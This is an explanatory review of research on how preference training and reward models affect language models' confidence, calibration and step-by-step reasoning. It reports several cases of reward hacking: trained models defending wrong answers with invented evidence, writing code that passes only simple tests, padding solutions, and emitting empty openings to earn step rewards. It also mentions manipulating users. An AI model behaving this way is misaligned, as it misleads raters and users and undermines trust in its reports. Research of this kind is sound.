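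People judged more of the models' answers correct after the models were trained, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions in QuALITY and by 18.3 on the programming problems in APPS. On the reading questions, the trained models got better at defending wrong answers, for example by picking out or inventing supporting evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed in other cases.

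Although nobody set out to train the models to deceive, the reward depended on whether an answer looked right. A model that couldn't solve a problem could therefore raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

The models often persuaded raters by explaining their answers. Readers may take evidence and argument as a sign that the model worked the answer out, when training has selected both for their effect on readers. Raters' approval of visible reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. The raters also had a time limit. People with an hour and a computer would have caught more of the errors, but commercial raters seldom have an hour for each answer.

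### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line giving a confidence score from 0 to 10. The scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), were random and so carried no information about quality.

In one test, two answers differed only in their confidence score. The two models tested, a reward model called ArmoRM and a model trained with DPO, consistently favoured the version with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. In another test, the good answer had a low confidence score and the bad answer had a high one. Both models then chose the bad answer much more often than when the answers had no scores.

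The researchers also used CommonsenseQA to compare published models from before and after preference training, asking each model to rate its confidence. The SFT models gave a range of scores, while the models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top.

They then ran PPO on Llama and Mistral themselves. The table shows Llama's calibration error, in percentage points, when it answered immediately and then stated its confidence. For the fourth column, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the ordinary reward model scored stated confidence directly. The last two columns show results for the remedies described below.

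| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO, asked for confidence | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

In Leng and colleagues' six tests of Llama, each with direct and step-by-step answers, ordinary PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons, although they write that it made calibration worse.

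Both findings can be true, because accuracy also changed. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On TruthfulQA, that puts average stated confidence at 87% for the SFT model and 89% after PPO. Accuracy rose more than confidence did, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank.

The fourth column is better evidence for the reward model's bias. By the same calculation, once the reward model scored stated confidence during training, average confidence reached about 99% on TruthfulQA and nearly 100% on CommonsenseQA. The model had learned to give almost every answer the highest confidence score, as expected from the 55% example when a reward gap applies to every question alike.

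Some of the overconfidence was present before training on the reward. On GSM8K, the SFT model answered 12% of the problems correctly when it had to answer immediately, but its stated confidence was about 98%.

### Two changes to the reward

Both remedies reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In the first, PPO-M, the researchers gave the reward model further training on comparisons that differ only in the added score:

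loss = −log σ( r(good, high) − r(good, low) ) − log σ( r(bad, low) − r(bad, high) )

The first term is small when the reward model scores a good answer higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and the second is small when it scores a bad answer higher with low confidence than with high confidence. Developers need no new human labels, because existing comparisons record which answer raters preferred.

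The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and then adjusts the result:

reward = r + 2 (r − average) (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average over recent answers. If an answer scores 0.3 above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.24 points and a confidence of 0.2 subtracts 0.18. If the answer scores 0.3 below the average, the signs reverse, so a confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.24.

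Both methods reduced Llama's calibration error on all four tests in the table and left accuracy much the same. General quality also changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama got 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. A version of PPO-M for DPO also lowered calibration error.

However, the improvement seems to come largely from lower confidence overall. On SciQ and CommonsenseQA, the models' stated confidence got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues report how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. For direct answers on SciQ, this was 65% after ordinary PPO, 61% with PPO-M and 59% with PPO-C. On CommonsenseQA it stayed between 56% and 58%.

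The PPO-C formula helps explain why. The adjustment grows in proportion to stated confidence, so a model gets the most reward by stating an extreme value. If its expected score is above average, the best confidence to state is 1, even when the model is only 60% sure. Neither method checks whether an answer is true. A "good" answer is one that raters or a reward model liked, so a persuasive wrong answer of the kind Wen and colleagues found would still get a bonus for confidence.

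### Almeida's argument

Diogo Almeida, one of InstructGPT's developers, made a broader case against human feedback at a conference, in *What's next after RLHF?* (Almeida, 2026). He argued of models trained this way that "no matter how wrong the models are, they will look right". When a model lacks the relevant information, he said, it tends towards whatever people are likely to prefer. The argument drew wide attention in September 2026, when his company, TypeSafe, launched a model called Jev.

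He traced this to an asymmetry in the reward model. It can easily learn to give expressions of doubt a lower score because they are visible in the text, whereas an error may be visible only to someone who knows the answer.

In a hypothetical example, an admission of ignorance always scores 0.5, while a confident answer scores 1 if it looks right and 0 if a rater catches a mistake. The model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question. If raters catch every error, guessing averages 0.3, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. If they catch only half of the errors, guessing averages 0.65 and becomes the better strategy.

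Almeida compared the effect to a known fault of generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images that a second network mistakes for real ones. These networks often stop producing rare kinds of image and keep to common ones that pass this test. In an interview published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Typesafe发布Jev* (2026), he argued that language models become similarly narrow, which distorts the probabilities they assign to different answers. He gave no derivation or experiment to support the analogy.

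Almeida also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Jev returns decisions with probabilities attached instead of written text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) contrasts it with existing models, which he describes as overconfident even when asked how sure they are. In the Chinese interview, he conceded that Jev's calibration still needs clear improvement.

Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Leng and colleagues support the central part of his account, because they show that rewards favoured answers that looked right or sounded sure. His stronger claim, that inventing facts is intrinsic to optimising for human preference, goes too far. Base models invent facts without any human feedback, and InstructGPT did so less often than GPT-3, though more often than models trained only to imitate demonstrations.

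### When raters reward doubt

The asymmetry he describes also depends on what raters are told to prefer. Telling raters to reward humility may partly explain why InstructGPT hedged even about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

The 55% example also works in reverse. If raters given new instructions choose the assured version only 45% of the time, the model's use of it falls from 88% to 12% in the ideal solution. Developers can reverse a taste for length the same way, by telling raters to reward brevity.

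But a preference for hedging is also a bias. If two models ignore what they know, one that hedges 88% of its answers is as poorly calibrated in its wording as one that hedges 12%. To teach a model when to be sure, raters would have to prefer assurance in right answers and doubt in wrong ones, which requires them to know which answers are right. Developers can tell raters to check answers, give them more time, or supply reference answers. When raters still can't check an answer, they can judge it only by its wording.

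## Whether preference training makes models overconfident

Reward models give confident answers higher scores, but that isn't enough to show that trained models end up overconfident, because the training may also change how often they are right. The conclusion also depends on whether researchers measure token probabilities, sampled confidence or stated confidence.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

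Early results on base models were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers to each question with letters and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. Because each option was a single token, the model didn't have to split its probability between different wordings of the same answer.

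In this format, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

For open questions, they had the model write an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 examples it became reasonably accurate.

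The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the training target. The largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other subjects, where they mostly underestimated its chance of being correct.

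### The same models after human feedback

As a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature, T, largely fixed them on three different tests. Temperature makes a model's probabilities more or less even:

new probability of an option = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The researchers set T to 2.5, which raises the odds between two options to the power 1/2.5. If a model gives one option 90% and the other 10%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, so the new probabilities are 71% and 29%. If the first option started at 99%, it would fall to 86%.

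Adjusting the temperature never changes the order of the options, so it could not have worked if RLHF had made the model's ranking of the answers unreliable. The training seems instead to have exaggerated the model's confidence by a similar amount on all three tests. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature adjustment can't repair.

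OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU questions before and after post-training. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of various exams, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the change.

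The plots compare only one model, GPT-4, before and after post-training. They can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any other training in between, and OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. They also show only the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D, not how sure it sounded. The same report warns that models can hedge excessively on harmless requests after RLHF.

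### Asking the model how sure it is

Users of ChatGPT never saw token probabilities, so a more practical test was to ask the model for its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with five assistants trained on human feedback. They compared stated confidence with sampled confidence, estimated from ten answers to each question. Several of the companies that made the assistants did not release token probabilities, so sampling was the only way to estimate how likely a model was to give each answer.

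The table gives calibration errors on SciQ's science questions. For the last column, the model gave four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable answer.

| Model | Sampled confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
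| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Tian and colleagues report that using stated confidence often cut the error by about half. On TriviaQA, asking ChatGPT for just one guess and a probability reduced its error from 0.140 to 0.068. On SciQ, most of the improvement came from asking for several guesses, and with only one guess both Claude models did worse than with sampling. Having to name alternatives seems to make a model less sure of its first choice. The researchers took the idea from psychology, where considering other answers reduces people's overconfidence.

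Even the better figures were poor on TruthfulQA. ChatGPT's error there was 0.451 with sampling and still 0.203 with four guesses.

Reasoning before the answer helped little. On SciQ, ChatGPT's error was 0.323 when it wrote a chain of thought, answered, and then stated its confidence in a second message. The error was 0.340 with the same two-message procedure but no reasoning, and 0.234 when ChatGPT was asked for the answer and the confidence together.

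Temperature also helped less than in Anthropic's experiment, reducing the error of ChatGPT's sampled confidence on SciQ only from 0.256 to 0.180. Ten samples may be too few for it to work well, since an answer that appears in all ten has a share of 100%, which no temperature can lower.

These results show that an assistant's stated confidence can be more accurate than the confidence estimated from its samples. They don't show that human feedback caused this, because Tian and colleagues did not ask base models to state their confidence. The researchers did compare the probabilities of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF, and calibration was generally worse afterwards.

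### Why predicting text keeps a model calibrated

Base models show good calibration even though nobody trains them for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, based on sampled confidence. They group a model's answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and treat the model as correct if its most common answer is right.

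Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Its training loss would then fall if it made its most likely answer slightly less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. The table shows the calculation for a simplified case with two possible answers per question. The last column shows the average reward if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

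| Probability of the favourite answer | Average training loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.696 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.60 |

The loss is lowest at 60%, where confidence equals accuracy. At 99%, the loss is large on the 40% of questions where the other answer is right, because the model gave that answer a probability of only 1%. Long training on next-token prediction should remove any miscalibration this easy to correct.

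Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds all the easy adjustments, and they support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements.

The reward, by contrast, keeps rising as the favourite answer becomes more likely, so a model that maximises reward should give its favourite every time. A KL penalty limits this, but perhaps not by much. With β at 0.1, the reward gap of 0.2 between the two answers multiplies the odds by about 7.4, as it did for assured wording. In the ideal solution, a model that initially gave its favourite 60% of the time now gives it 92% of the time, though the favourite is still right only 60% of the time.

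Preference training can push a model to always give its favourite answer even if the reward is perfectly accurate and nobody prefers confident wording. A user who asks once benefits, getting the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 52% from the calibrated model. Some of the overconfidence that sampling reveals is therefore a side effect of giving the best guess more consistently.

The theory doesn't rule out calibration after reward training. It only removes the reason to expect it.

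### Predicting one's own answers

The argument also assumes that, before it starts writing, a language model can estimate how often it will end up at a given answer. Without that estimate, it could not adjust its probabilities from the first token to make an answer such as "Paris" less likely. Such an estimate is plausible for a question about a capital city but less so for a problem that takes ten lines of algebra.

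Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They fine-tuned a small add-on to each model to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of final answers the model would give. This task did not require finding the right answer. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the original model was also well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly mainly when the model reasoned step by step.

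### Comparing base and instruct models

The same researchers then ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They tested base and instruct versions on four datasets, which were GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models) and a set of mostly competition-level maths problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question. The prompt contained five examples and called for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, in maths, a chain of thought.

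Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, since a weak model can be calibrated by being unsure. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

A result that holds across so many models is strong evidence that instruct models tend to be more overconfident than base models. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because developers may train instruct models with different proportions of demonstrations, human comparisons and other kinds of reinforcement learning.

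The cleanest test of cause compared the base model Mistral 7B with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations and a version that had the same kind of fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration, rather than the fine-tuning on demonstrations. The theory predicts this result because that fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

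However, the comparison covers one family of small models and tests DPO, not the PPO that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) partly fills this gap. Its theoretical analysis predicts that PPO, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, all cause overconfidence. In its experiments on Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO both made the model's confidence less reliable. The paper proposes a further round of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs as a remedy.

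Training a model to imitate demonstrations can also make it too certain. The most certain model in OpenAI's bias tests had been trained only on demonstrations, and Leng and colleagues' SFT model was already overconfident before PPO, which mostly lowered the calibration error of its stated confidence. The case against preference training is therefore strongest for token probabilities and sampled answers. Results for stated confidence depend on the model, the question and how the researcher asks.

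### Why reasoning disturbs the measurement

Chain of thought made calibration worse even in base models, which had received no human feedback. Base models were calibrated when they answered maths problems immediately, because they spread their guesses widely and were often wrong. Their confidence became too low when they wrote out their reasoning.

According to the theory, calibration should fail here because a model that needs written steps to reach an answer can't estimate in advance what that answer will be. Next-token training therefore can't easily correct the model's confidence.

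The model appears underconfident because of how the researchers score the samples. Suppose a base model writes 50 solutions to a problem. 30 of them reach the correct answer, and the other 20 make different mistakes and end in many different wrong answers. The model's confidence is the share of solutions that give the most common answer, which is 60% here. If the same thing happens on every problem, the most common answer is right 100% of the time, and the model looks underconfident by 40 percentage points.

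A reader who sees one solution has only a 60% chance of seeing the correct answer, so the sampled confidence is a good estimate for that reader. The model is underconfident only about the result of a vote among 50 solutions.

Instruct models that reasoned in writing were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder maths problems. Evidently, many of an instruct model's solutions to a hard problem can agree on the same wrong answer. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't reliably make a model overconfident or underconfident.

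### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put more of the blame on how developers score models than on what raters prefer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected scores are:

guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

"I don't know": 0

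Guessing improves the expected test score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. A developer who picks training data, methods and models by their test scores will therefore tend to get models that guess. This would happen even if graders caught every error, whereas in Almeida's account the problem comes from errors that raters miss.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should say that it doesn't know. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3.

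Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower. When the instructions explained the scoring and told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini correctly answered some questions it would otherwise have declined, and its accuracy score rose above o4-mini's.

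Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. They told the models that declining to answer would earn a set share of the credit for a correct answer. The models declined more often as that share rose, but at 75% and 90%, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question.

This is good evidence that the models were overconfident about when to answer, and the expected scores show that ordinary tests encourage such overconfidence. But it isn't evidence that the tests caused the overconfidence, because the experiment changed the instructions given to finished models, not the scores developers used while training them. A bias in the reward model could have produced the same behaviour.

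### When calibration and honesty diverge

An example from the same research shows how much the kinds of confidence can differ. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked definite, and only the disagreement between them revealed that they were guesses.

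A base model may invent a birthday because it is calibrated. A calibrated model with no basis for choosing among 365 dates spreads its probability over them, and it still picks one when it has to answer. Kalai and colleagues proved a more general version of this for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no errors.

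A model that replied "I don't know" every time would avoid those errors, but its answers would no longer follow the probabilities it learned from text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in the base model's sense. Their definition of calibration is weak and concerns the probabilities of whole texts, so their argument doesn't justify giving wrong answers with 90% confidence. It does mean that some departure from the base model's probabilities is desirable, and that a calibration plot alone can't show whether post-training has made a model less honest.

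### Confidence in a model's own answers

A chat assistant uses a format that marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this format contributes to overconfidence. They compared base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU, running each instruct version both with a plain prompt and in its usual chat format. The table gives the calibration error of the probabilities the models assigned to the four answer options.

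| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The instruct versions were more accurate but worse calibrated in every case. On average, training added 13 percentage points to the calibration error and the chat format added almost 3 more, so most of the increase came from a lasting change in the model. That change varied widely, adding more than 30 points to the error of Gemma's smaller model but only about 2 to that of Llama's larger one.

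The researchers then showed the instruct models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the assistant's own message in one condition and as part of the user's message in the other.

All six models gave higher confidence when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". For the larger Llama model, the difference in stated percentage was only 1.5 points. Moving the answer into the user's message also improved calibration, and people who use these models can do this without retraining them.

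This experiment isolates the effect of presentation well because only the position of the answer changed. However, the answer labelled as the assistant's "own" was usually one the model would not have chosen, because the researchers presented all four options in turn. The test also doesn't show which stage of training created the bias. Assistants learn from demonstrations in which the assistant's messages are mostly correct, so imitation alone might teach a model to trust whatever appears in its own messages.

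The stated percentages in this study were much less accurate than those Tian and colleagues obtained, with errors above 0.4 for every instruct model in the chat format. But Tian and colleagues asked models about answers they had just given, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about the three wrong options for every question, which the models often rated highly too. Base models also did badly on this task, with errors between 0.17 and 0.52, so human feedback can't be the only reason models state their confidence poorly.

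Outsiders can seldom make such before-and-after comparisons for the largest commercial models, because companies rarely release the base versions. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's two plots from 2023 are still one of the few published comparisons of a leading commercial model's confidence before and after post-training.

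## Human feedback on each step of a solution

InstructGPT's labellers ranked whole answers, so their feedback didn't show which step of a solution was wrong. From 2022, researchers also asked people to judge each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguished outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on every step of the reasoning, including the one that states the result.

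The two differ when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. In one problem, a model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct answer. The table shows the labels for this solution, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

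| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 1 | 1 |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0 |

Outcome supervision labels every step of a solution by whether the final answer is correct. In process supervision, a person finds the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones are labeled incorrect, because each label records whether the solution is sound up to that point. A solution that contains a major mistake but reaches the correct answer therefore scores 1 under outcome supervision and 0 under process supervision.

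### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both approaches on GSM8K with a base model of 70 billion parameters. In the most outcome-based version, they showed the model five solved examples, had it write many solutions, and repeatedly fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, they fine-tuned the model on solutions written by people.

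Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. The last column of the table gives the share of solutions with the right final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
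| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to about the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. The figures for reasoning mistakes are noisy because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either rater saw it.

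Most of the difference also comes from imitating human solutions, not from people's judgements of steps. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of those judgements, and the improvement from 4.4% to 3.5% is well within the noise.

One reason may be that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps even though it was trained on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is less likely to spoil the result. For example, an assistant could raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

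The scores were also a useful measure of confidence. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### How OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. They fine-tuned the GPT-4 base model to write each step on its own line and had it solve problems from the MATH dataset.

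Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but did not bring the solution closer. In nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They saw the right final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

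To avoid wasting the labellers' time on solutions with obvious errors, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest reward model. The model must have missed a mistake in each of them. They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

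The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. 14% of the solutions end in the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct. A label based only on the final answer would have marked all the correct steps in the failed solutions as wrong.

The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities:

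score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying ten steps at 98% each gives a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08. Multiplying also slightly disadvantages long solutions, since every extra step lowers the score.

Lightman and colleagues had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They report that the solution the process reward model ranked highest was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote.

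The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels with every amount of data. They think DeepMind's earlier result arose because people had labelled only 1,560 solutions. Their own curves also show the two methods performing similarly when there is that little step feedback and plenty of outcome feedback.

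Even the best reward model missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted 5 favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6. But Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are 10 favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The reward model accepted the mistake, which looks reasonable.

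### Ranking solutions and training on scores

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced these results, attributes them to a model trained with a reward for each correct step. That is misleading, because OpenAI used the step labels to train only the reward model and never trained the generator on the reward model's scores. A single solution from the generator would have been of the same quality as before. The improvement required generating 1,860 solutions and discarding all but one.

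Training the generator on step scores is also riskier than using them to rank its solutions. Ranking only selects from solutions the generator has already produced, while reinforcement learning makes high-scoring solutions more common, including those with mistakes the reward model misses.

Uesato and colleagues had tried a mild form of such training. At each step, their model generated 96 candidates and the process reward model picked one. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions. With this method, 12.9% of final answers were wrong, about the same as the 12.7% they got by choosing whole solutions with an outcome reward model.

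In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained two small reward models on PRM800K, one to score steps and one to score whole solutions. They then used these models with PPO to train a generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The best version trained with step scores solved 33% more GSM8K problems than before, but every version trained with step scores did worse on MATH. The whole-solution reward model improved accuracy on MATH by about 18% but did not improve it on GSM8K. These are relative gains for a very small model, so they may amount to only a few percentage points. Pan and colleagues suggest that their reward model was too small to judge difficult mathematics.

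### What adding and averaging reward

Developers have to turn the step scores into rewards for PPO, and how they combine the scores changes what the model learns. The table compares three invented solutions. The first has four sound steps that score 0.9 each. In the second, one of the four steps is a mistake and scores 0.1. The third adds six true but pointless statements to the second, each scoring 0.9.

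| Combined score | Sound | Faulty | Faulty and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Lowest step | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding the scores makes padding the best strategy, with more than twice the reward of the sound solution. Averaging them lowers the reward by 0.20 for the mistake, but padding restores 0.12 of that. Multiplying the scores and taking the lowest one both penalize the mistake heavily, and multiplying also discourages extra steps. Step scores can therefore push a model to write out more or less of its working, depending on how they are combined.

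Pan and colleagues tried all of these except the sum, and gave the model the combined score at the end of the solution. Using the average or the lowest step score made the model worse. Using the highest score gave the best result on GSM8K, though it lets a model earn full reward for a solution full of errors if one step is good. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of sounder reasoning, which they did not measure separately.

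In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested the usual reinforcement learning rule, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They used a larger reward model, also trained on PRM800K. Opening remarks about a problem tended to score well, while attempts to solve it often contained mistakes. The model being trained learned to discuss problems without solving them, and training collapsed after 25 updates.

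They then based credit on the lowest-scoring step and gave none to later steps. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 39.5% to 48.3%, the same average as training on checked final answers. (They report 49.3%, but the five scores they list average 48.3%.) It also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many updates. Their reward model was over 20 times the size of Pan and colleagues', which may be why using the lowest score worked for them. With a weak reward model, one misjudged step can decide the whole reward.

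Even this version failed after about 270 updates, when the model began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The reward model processed text from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced this behavior and raised the average to 53.3%, although nearly all of that further gain came from a single test.

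### The case for and against step feedback

The main technical argument for process supervision is that it assigns credit more precisely. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole solution wrong provides little information. Labels on each step show where the solution went wrong and how much of it was right.

Lightman and colleagues also saw a safety benefit in feedback on each step, because it rewards reasoning that people can follow and approve of, rather than any reasoning that happens to work. Safer methods often perform somewhat worse, as InstructGPT's did on academic tests, but here the safer method ranked solutions better. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people judge each action on its own merits, a model gains nothing by manipulating their later judgements. Neither group tested these safety arguments outside mathematics.

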